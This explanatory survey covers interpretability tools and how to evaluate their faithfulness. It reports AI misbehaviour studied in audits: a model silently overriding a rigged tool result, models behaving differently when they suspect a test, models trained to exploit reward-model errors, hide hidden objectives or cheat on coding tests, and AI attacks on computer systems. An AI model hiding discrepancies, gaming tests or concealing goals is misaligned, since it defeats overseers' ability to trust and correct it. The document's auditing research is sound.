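A model can hold information in its activations without using it. A model that has just read a loan application probably encodes the postcode somewhere, whether or not the postcode affects its decision. The main tools differ in whether they can show that information is present or that the model uses it.

| Tool | What it does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A small classifier learns to predict something, such as the postcode's region, from the activations | Presence |
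| Sparse autoencoder | Breaks activations into features, which people or language models then describe | Presence |
| Activation verbalizer | A language model learns to describe an activation in words | Presence, if the description is true |
| Attribution graph | Uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to one output | Use, as an estimate |
| Ablation and steering | Ablation sets a feature to zero and steering adds something to the activations, to see whether the output changes | Use, for the prompts tested |

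Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the difference with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals accurately from a layer's activations, those activations contain information about refusal. But the layer may not produce the refusals, because something earlier in the model could affect both the activations and the refusals. If altering the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer does affect refusals on those prompts. Other mechanisms may still contribute, and the result may not hold for new ways of tricking the model. Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often treat evidence that a model contains information as evidence that the model uses it.

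Even close agreement between a probe and a sparse autoencoder can't show that the model uses the information they detect. To show that, one of the tools has to test whether changing the information changes the model's output.

### A tool that describes activations in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained verbalizers for several of Anthropic's models. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction:

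fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error / mean squared distance from the average activation)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Text can score well without being true or even readable, so the two parts could develop a private code whose words mean something different to a human reader. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

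### The answer that ignored the tool

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored wrong or surprising tool outputs. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

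The model might have given that reply because it misread the tool's result, redid the sum afterwards, or was deliberately hiding the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that number for its reply. They also mentioned deception and an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch, not that it planned to deceive.

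The researchers then used an attribution graph to test the account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote the answer, it drew on both its own earlier result and the tool's 492, but more strongly on its own result.

The graph supports the account of where 491 came from. It doesn't test whether the model meant to mislead anyone, so that interpretation still depends on the verbalizer. The graph also only estimates influence, so a more direct test would be to suppress the features for 91 and see whether the model then outputs 492.

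### From Russian replies to the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared, which suggested that the word was not the cause. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

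They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

The model seemed to fix on a language with so little evidence that the researchers guessed some of its training examples were faulty, with the prompts translated into English and the replies left in the original language. They later found training data that matched this description.

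This is better evidence than agreement from a second tool, because the data exist independently of the verbalizer and the researchers had predicted what they would look like. It doesn't prove the cause, because a large training set contains many kinds of faulty example. Retraining the model without the examples the researchers found would test whether those examples were the cause.

### When the verbalizer is wrong

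The verbalizer often makes false claims about the text the model has read, and the rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, it named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the verbalizer's claims about the text and check them. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the subject.

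The researchers also ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each passage. Claims from the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier tokens. They therefore give more weight to recurring themes than to isolated details.

A claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens has useful but weak support, because the tokens share nearly all their context and the same verbalizer describes them. A verbalizer that tends to associate a dynasty with its most famous king may name him at every token. Looking for repeated claims should filter out random errors better than habitual ones, as should averaging several runs of one explanation tool.

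The reconstructor can also be used to check the claims in a description. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

These results all concern claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading the input. Investigators usually care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", and nobody knows whether recurrence predicts the truth of those claims as reliably.

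### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so investigators want to know when a model suspects one without saying so. Because they can't observe the suspicion directly, they check their measurement of it by changing things that should raise or lower the suspicion and seeing whether the measurement rises or falls as expected.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model grade the verbalizer's description for each one. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97% of them.

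| Change | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use evaluations instead of ordinary coding sessions | Higher | Over 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% (2 of 50) in the coding sessions |
| Steer the model towards or away from the idea of being tested | Higher or lower | As expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewrite the prompts to look more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within the noise |

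On seven of the ten evaluations in the top row, the model wrote nothing about being tested, so the verbalizer picked up something that a reader of the output would have missed.

Each of the three tests has a weakness. Evaluation prompts look different from ordinary ones, and so do prompts rewritten for realism. Activations also encode a prompt's format, so the verbalizer could be responding to an exam-like format even if the model has not concluded that it is being tested. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but the researchers added the "being tested" signal at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may have described only the signal they added.

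The percentages also depend heavily on the counting rule. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of descriptions, independently of one another, about 5% of responses would have at least one false alarm among their 50 descriptions. At 1%, 39% of responses would. Sampling can also miss real awareness. On a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about being tested more often than the verbalizer detected such awareness, because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage. A score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

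### How independent the checks are

The earlier argument about shared error applies here too: agreement counts for less when two checks tend to fail together.

| Check on the verbalizer | What it shares with the verbalizer |
|---|---|
| The claim recurs at neighbouring tokens | The verbalizer itself and most of the context |
| Deleting the claim worsens reconstruction | A reconstructor trained together with the verbalizer |
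| Sparse autoencoder features match the claim | The same activations |
| An attribution graph supports the claim | The same model, but a different way of reading it |
| Changing the prompt has the predicted effect | Only the model |
| Matching training data turn up | Nothing, apart from the idea of what to look for |

A verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer what the model being studied would plausibly be thinking and describe that instead of what the activation contains. Probes and sparse autoencoders use much simpler calculations, which leave less room for this kind of invention but may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. These differences are a good reason to use both kinds of tool.

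A verbalizer's text can also help test whether a model uses the information the text describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6, through a formula in its instructions, that even numbers would earn a reward, and then asked for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at a single token. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they added a random change.

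This is stronger evidence than a similar experiment with a poem, in which changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description made the model end its rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. That edit may simply have made mouse-related words more likely, whereas changing "reward" to "penalty" adds no mention of odd numbers. But the original behaviour varied with small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

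If a verbalizer repeatedly mentions an applicant's neighbourhood, a lender could first change the postcode and rerun the model, since this is the most independent check. If the decision changes, an attribution graph or ablation could help show how the postcode affects it. If the decision doesn't change for any of a varied set of applicants, the model may contain the neighbourhood information but not use it to decide.

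### Three attributions that agree

Evaluators can also apply SHAP and similar tools to the features of a sparse autoencoder. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement between such tools identifies features that matter to the model. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and sentences from film reviews. They trained two probes on the autoencoder's features to predict whether a sentence was positive. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that took 116 features as input.

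They then attributed each probe's output to its features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, and also ranked the features by their weights in the probe. For the neural network, the three tools' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The ranking by weight had almost no correlation with any of them (0.04 at most).

To measure each feature's actual effect, they increased the feature inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this changed the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. The table shows how well each method predicted the size and direction of these effects. Correlations in bold remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

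| Probe | Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input (identical here) | **0.26** | −0.05 |
| Linear | Weights | 0.10 | **0.41** |
| Neural network | SHAP | **0.28** | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | **0.28** | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural network | Weights | −0.01 | Not applicable |

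Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness. The results support this for direction but are less clear for size. On the neural network, the three tools that agreed all did better than the one that disagreed, although none did well.

The tools' shared failure on direction may come from their shared baseline. For the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is

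weight × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the baseline sentences)

The researchers drew 2,000 test sentences and 100 baseline sentences at random from the same collection. The two averages should be almost equal, so the sign of their difference is mostly luck. Multiplying a weight by that difference makes the sign of the result mostly random, which would explain why the weights predicted direction and the attributions didn't. Attributions for single sentences avoid this averaging and did slightly better on direction, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 for the two probes when the researchers looked only at active features.

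The attributions explained the probes, but the experiment tested them by intervening on GPT-2. An attribution could describe a probe perfectly and still fail the test because the probe relies on information that GPT-2 doesn't use.

In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited 100 sentences in a known way and checked whether attributions could identify the features that had changed. SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, but only 0.52 when they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that a deletion may change many features slightly instead of a few features a lot. Auditors should therefore not rely on these attributions to tell whether a missing detail mattered. The study covers only one small model, one layer and one task, so the figures may not apply to current models.

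### Nine scores for one feature

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have language models describe them. An explainer model writes a description of each feature based on snippets of text that activate it. A scorer then uses the description to predict where the feature is active.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system to find out why descriptions of a model's features fail. They used 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google. Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) described each feature, and three metrics scored each description, giving nine scores per feature.

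| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Fuzz | Can Llama use the description to tell correctly marked words from randomly marked ones? |
| Detection | Can Llama use it to tell which snippets activate the feature? |
| Embedding | Is the description closer in meaning to snippets that activate the feature than to others? |

If a description's detection score is high but its fuzzing score is low, the description probably captures the general subject but misses the particular words that activate the feature. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

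The nine scores are far from independent, though. Llama produced six of them and also wrote a third of the descriptions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Llama may favour its own descriptions, but expect the problem to be smaller because it classifies text for these metrics rather than judging quality.

Some faults don't show up in any of the nine scores. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each description seemed accurate when read separately. An expert noticed the arbitrary split only by comparing the two features.

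Three experts each spent about two hours using the system to sort features into five categories, including well explained, badly described, and too noisy to describe. A classifier extended their judgements to the remaining features. Kim and colleagues compared the results with labels that one of them had assigned to 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that counts rare and common categories equally.

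| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules, based mainly on the scores | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier filling in the rest | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert's own labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The fixed rules recognised only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well-explained, while the experts recognised 67% to 87%. A set of good scores is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a single idea.

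The comparison probably makes the combined experts look better than they are. It covered only the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand, so the combined result never relied on the classifier, which did badly. The reference labels are also one researcher's judgements, not ground truth.

Agreement between explainers can influence the person checking them. One expert read the explainers' consensus before looking at the snippets, and later reversed three judgements. The two experts who looked at the snippets first didn't have this problem. Evaluators should form their own view of the evidence before they see where the tools agree. They also need a separate test of what a feature does to the output, because all nine scores concern only when the feature is active.

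### Whether the tools help investigators

These tools are useful in practice if they help people or AI agents find more problems. Researchers can test this by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking investigators to find it.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a game. Researchers used invented documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the AI systems that score answers during training, make 52 particular errors. One of these errors was overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. The researchers trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide its reasons. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model.

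Three of the four teams found the cause, and the one that did not had no access to the training data. In the best-performing team, one researcher took 90 minutes to find a sparse autoencoder feature that led to the invented documents. Anthropic found the documents equally well by searching the training data for the same phrase the researcher had used as a prompt, so the team's success does not show that the tool extracted something the model was hiding.

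The autoencoder did better on the narrower question of why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the data for the recipe found only other recipes. The features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. The combination worked because one tool suggested a cause and an intervention tested it. Only four teams took part in the game, too few to show how much each tool contributes in general.

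Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents. Agents with a verbalizer could find the cause of the model's errors without any training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. The verbalizer named the invented study that described the errors, although that study wasn't in its own training text. But it had started as a copy of the faulty model, so the information may have come from its own weights instead of the activations it was reading. The verbalizer's output is still useful to someone who only needs a lead, but it is less independent evidence.

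When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and adding the verbalizer didn't help. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they mostly searched in the wrong place.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The table shows the average effect of adding one of five tools that read or alter the model's internals.

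| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Imitate answers that don't confess | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From example conversations | Imitate answers that don't confess | Almost none |
| From documents describing it | Also learn from confessions as bad examples | Down 3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Also learn from confessions as bad examples | Down 3.8 points |

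One bad tool may account for much of the harm. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. That drop alone would lower a five-tool average by 2.6 percentage points. Steered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted time on these.

The 12 tools tested include some that don't use internals. On the hardest models (bottom row), nine of the 12 did worse than chat alone, and none raised success by more than 2.1 points. Each tool had 224 runs on these models, so a difference of a few points could be chance. The evidence that the tools failed to help on hard cases is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

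The most successful added tools prompted the target model and used no information from its internals. The best one had another language model write varied openings for the target to continue, and raised overall success to 58%. For one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of these prompting tools raised it to 15.

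Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why useful evidence can fail to help an agent:

- It may hardly use the tool. Agents never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.
- The tool may distract it. Agents with summaries from another auditing program questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone.
- It may not see what the evidence means. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming tests, but agents asked general coding questions and missed that the model was cheating on such tests.

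A more capable agent might handle all three problems better. *AuditBench* also paired chat with only one tool at a time, so it doesn't show whether cross-checking several internal tools helps investigators.

### How far developers rely on them

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic wants to use such tools now. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which Lindsey says makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that reads activations directly. Over the previous year, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and towards research that could help with safety within about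 18 months. This includes investigating incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems.

Anthropic's shift towards practical uses resembles one at Google DeepMind that Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are still poorly understood.

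Limited compute also restricts what developers can monitor. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes and sparse autoencoders take much less compute, so a developer could use them to choose which passages the natural language autoencoder should describe. It would then miss whatever those tools failed to flag, unless the developer also gave it some passages chosen at random.

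## Fixing choices in advance and reporting conflicts

An evaluator who compares explanation tools has to choose the tools, metrics, baseline, perturbation size (how much the input is changed), data and rule for combining scores. With three baselines, four perturbation sizes and five metrics, there are 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 possible analyses, and a second dataset makes 120. An evaluator who can use any one of the five metrics or average any group of them has 31 options for the score, and so 3 × 4 × 31 = 372 possible results on one dataset.

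Suppose two tools are equally good, and each analysis has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a significant advantage for the tool the evaluator prefers. If the 60 analyses were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. Real analyses overlap because they score the same explanations, but even if the 60 were equivalent to only five independent ones, the chance would be 23%. A reader who sees only the favourable analysis can't tell how many others the evaluator ran.

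This selection is not necessarily dishonest. An evaluator who adjusts the settings until the results look sensible is also choosing an analysis by its outcome. *X Hacking* (2024) describes a related problem, in which someone tries one defensible model after another until SHAP gives the explanation they want.

### Settings that change the winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, deliberately searched for favourable settings. Their faithfulness metric replaces pixels in order of attribution and measures the area under the curve of the model's score, so lower is better. They compared three tools on four image collections. They varied the step size (three options), the replacement for the pixels (two kinds of noise, or blur) and whether the attributions were normalised first, which gave 18 combinations, all based on common practice.

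On handwritten digits, changing only the replacement moved LRP from last place to first:

| Tool | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Simple gradients | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

They then looked for the settings that gave each tool its best score. Using those settings lowered the scores by 66% to 82%, but those figures probably exaggerate the effect. The scores appear to be total areas, not averages per step, so replacing twice as many pixels per step would roughly halve a score even if the explanation stayed the same.

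The changes in order are better evidence. In a second search, Wickstrøm and colleagues maximised the gap between one tool and the other two. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three tools come first. (Only scores in the same row are comparable.)

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Simple gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool (standard settings) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
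| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Simple gradients | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

In the last two rows, the winner leads by only about 2%, so these results might have counted as ties if the uncertainty had been reported. On ImageNet and on pictures of clothing, simple gradients stayed first whichever tool the search was set up to favour, although on ImageNet their lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3% to 0.6%.

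Wickstrøm and colleagues note that metrics with few settings, such as those that check whether importance falls in the right region, are harder to manipulate. But these metrics don't test faithfulness, so they can't replace metrics that do.

### Insertion and deletion scores

The replacement can determine which tool ranks best even when the model is linear, as *Back to the Baseline* proves. Suppose the model's output is x₁ + 3x₂, with inputs of 6 and 1. Setting each input to zero lowers the output by 6 and 3, so a deletion metric favours tools that rank x₁ first, such as Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Adding the same amount of noise to each input changes the output three times as much for x₂, which favours simple gradients, which rank x₂ first.

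The same paper tested more than 15 tools on an image classifier, using 11 ways to replace pixels. Deletion rankings varied greatly with the replacement, while insertion rankings were steadier. But insertion starts from an image with every pixel replaced, and on average 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. So a ranking that is stable across settings can still be a poor guide to how the model treats ordinary images.

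In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (October 2026) reported a case in which the order stayed the same. They subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area, so a higher score is better, and tried three replacements on one image classifier. The tool RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image. Their own tool, Ra-NEM, is a network trained to do well on the insertion and deletion curves.

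| Tool | Zero | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.429 |
| RISE | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.266 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.138 |

The order is the same in every column, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE falls from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM's training used all three replacements, so the table doesn't show how it would do with one not used in training. Three tools on one classifier are too few to show that rankings are generally stable.

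Whether a high or low score is good can depend on which response is measured. A low deletion area is normally good, because the predicted probability fell quickly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) instead records how often the predicted label changes, so a high deletion area is good. Reports should state which response they measured. They should also show insertion and deletion separately, as *READ* (2026) does for video under two ways of removing parts of a clip, because the difference between the two scores doesn't show whether insertion or deletion produced it.

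### What fixed settings can and can't do

If evaluators fix the settings before they see any results, they can't pick the settings that gave the result they wanted. Using the same settings throughout also makes results comparable. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) benchmarked 13 tools on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 images and metric settings for all of them. Grad-CAM's highest-ranked pixel fell inside a box around the object in 98% of images for ResNet-50 but only 55% for the newer EfficientViT-B2, a gap that different metric settings can't explain.

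Scores can mislead even when every tool is tested against the same boxes. These boxes were so large that a random point landed inside one 61% of the time, so a high score didn't show that a tool had located the object precisely. On another classifier, Swin-B, Grad-CAM scored 100%, although only 51% of its attribution fell within the object's outline. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of attribution inside the outline, VarGrad, which uses the variance of gradients under noise, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight classifiers.

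To save computing time, Nishankar and colleagues calculated faithfulness correlation with 20 random changes per image instead of the software's default of 100. The tools' average scores all lay between −0.072 and 0.085 and did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). They restrict this finding to the settings they tested. They also took the absolute value of every attribution beforehand, so the metric treated a pixel that counted against the class as if it counted in favour. This may have lowered the correlations.

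A lender that always replaces income with zero can compare its scores from year to year, but zero may still be the wrong baseline for a notice that compares applicants with those who barely passed.

Fixing the settings early also doesn't guarantee that they are neutral. Someone who knows that zeros favour Integrated Gradients can choose zeros before running anything. The plan should therefore justify each setting by the explanation's claim, and others should be able to read it.

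Plans also meet unexpected problems, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives a good example of how to handle them. The paper studies circuits, which are sets of connections inside a language model that supposedly produce a behaviour. Mahale published a dated plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Mahale also logged every departure from the plan and whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result. One of the seven methods for finding circuits crashed every time, and Mahale reported the failure instead of repairing the software.

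### Reporting a range of settings

When several settings are defensible, an evaluator can report them all. Mahale examined whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in compatible ways. They would need to if developers used circuits in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale used GPT-2 Small and a single task, working out which person in a sentence receives something. The study varied seven choices, including the metric and the method for finding circuits, and used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and location.

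Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Two randomly chosen statements differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. When the same metric was used throughout, two statements still differed 59.4% of the time.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only the locations of equal-sized circuits, 27.1% of pairs disagreed, versus 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contained real information, but the choice of settings still mattered. Results for larger models could differ.

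Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a minimum share of the settings supports it, such as 80%. A lender can apply the same idea to its 60 analyses. If LIME wins 39 and SHAP wins 21, 65% of the analyses support LIME. The chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

1 − (39 × 38 + 21 × 20) / (60 × 59) = 0.46

These figures depend on which settings the lender includes. Adding ten near-copies of a setting that favours LIME would raise LIME's share but add little evidence. If some settings test a different claim, such as the effect of having no income, the lender should report them separately instead of treating their disagreement with the other settings as uncertainty.

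Wickstrøm and colleagues also ranked their tools under every setting and averaged the ranks. Simple gradients came last overall, although they ranked first on three of the four collections under the standard settings. LRP's narrow lead over KernelSHAP means little, because the ranks varied widely and the published averages contain a small inconsistency. They acknowledge that the average also depends on which tools they compared and takes much more computing than a single setting.

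AI systems can do some of this extra work. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which concerns data analysis in general, argues that AI systems make it practical to map many possible analyses. It also finds that people can steer the distribution of the AI analysts' conclusions, and recommends publishing the exact prompts.

### Keeping some evidence out of the choice

The winning tool's score is usually too high, because the evaluator picked the tool for its score. If five equally good tools have scores with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ, the highest score will be about 1.16σ too high on average. Scoring the winner again on new applicants removes this bias, but it can't reveal a flaw in the metric.

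A second metric that played no part in the choice can reveal such a flaw if it tests the same claim in a different way. Møller and colleagues checked Ra-NEM on metrics it was not trained for. On ResNet-50, replacing 17% of the image in Ra-NEM's order changed the prediction, compared with 24% for RISE. This test is closely related to deletion, so it provides limited new evidence. Ra-NEM was also the most robust of the nine tools. Robustness is more independent of the training target, but it is a different quality.

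A reserved metric can serve as an independent test only once. If the selected tool does badly on it and the evaluator switches to another tool, the metric has become part of the selection, and the new choice needs a fresh test.

### A reporting template

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It covers the question, the method and the evidence, but has no item for the number of analyses or the handling of conflicts. Their example for a credit model gives an infidelity of 0.012 but omits the measure of stability that the checklist requires. It also gives no reference score to show whether 0.012 is good.

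The template below keeps their ten items and adds four. It describes an invented evaluation in which a lender uses 400 refused applicants to compare SHAP and LIME for notices that give two reasons.

| Item | What the lender reports |
|---|---|
| Added: claim | Bringing the two stated features to the level of applicants who just passed would lower the risk score more than changing any other two |
| 1. Model and output | A set of decision trees; log-odds of default for each applicant |
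| 2. Features and display | 20 separate features; the notice names the two that raise risk most, without numbers |
| 3. Baseline | Applicants up to 10 points above the pass mark |
| 4. Removal rule | Interventional, with values from the baseline applicants |
| 5. Sampling | Exact calculation for SHAP; 5,000 altered copies per applicant for LIME |
| 6. Mathematical guarantees | SHAP's attributions add up to the difference from the baseline; LIME's may not |
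| 7. Random variation | Two LIME runs gave the same reasons 91% of the time; SHAP did not vary |
| 8. Sanity check | Both tools' rankings changed almost completely after retraining on shuffled outcomes |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Faithfulness scores below; after slight changes to the input, the reasons stayed the same for 88% of applicants with SHAP and 84% with LIME |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Income and loan size are correlated, so some altered applicants are unrealistic |
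| Added: analyses | Six planned: two metrics with baselines up to 5, 10 and 20 points above the pass mark; comprehensiveness chooses the tool |
| Added: departures from the plan | One, after seeing the results: a baseline of all applicants, which gave the same winners |
| Added: conflicts | LIME wins on comprehensiveness and SHAP on sufficiency, with all three planned baselines |

These are the scores for the main baseline:

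| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.9 | **1.1** |
| LIME | **2.3** | 1.6 |
| Shuffled SHAP attributions | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Gap between SHAP and LIME (95% interval) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.7) |

Both intervals exclude zero, so noise probably didn't cause the conflict. The lender had already decided to choose by comprehensiveness, so it chooses LIME. It publishes both scores without averaging them because the two metrics test different claims. SHAP's better sufficiency score is a reason not to present LIME's two features alone as enough to explain the refusal.

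Even if LIME beats SHAP, the claim in the first row may be false, because another pair of features might lower the score even more. Twenty features form only 190 pairs, so the lender can test them all. If LIME identifies the best pair for only 71% of applicants, the lender should report that figure and take the reasons for the notices directly from these tests.
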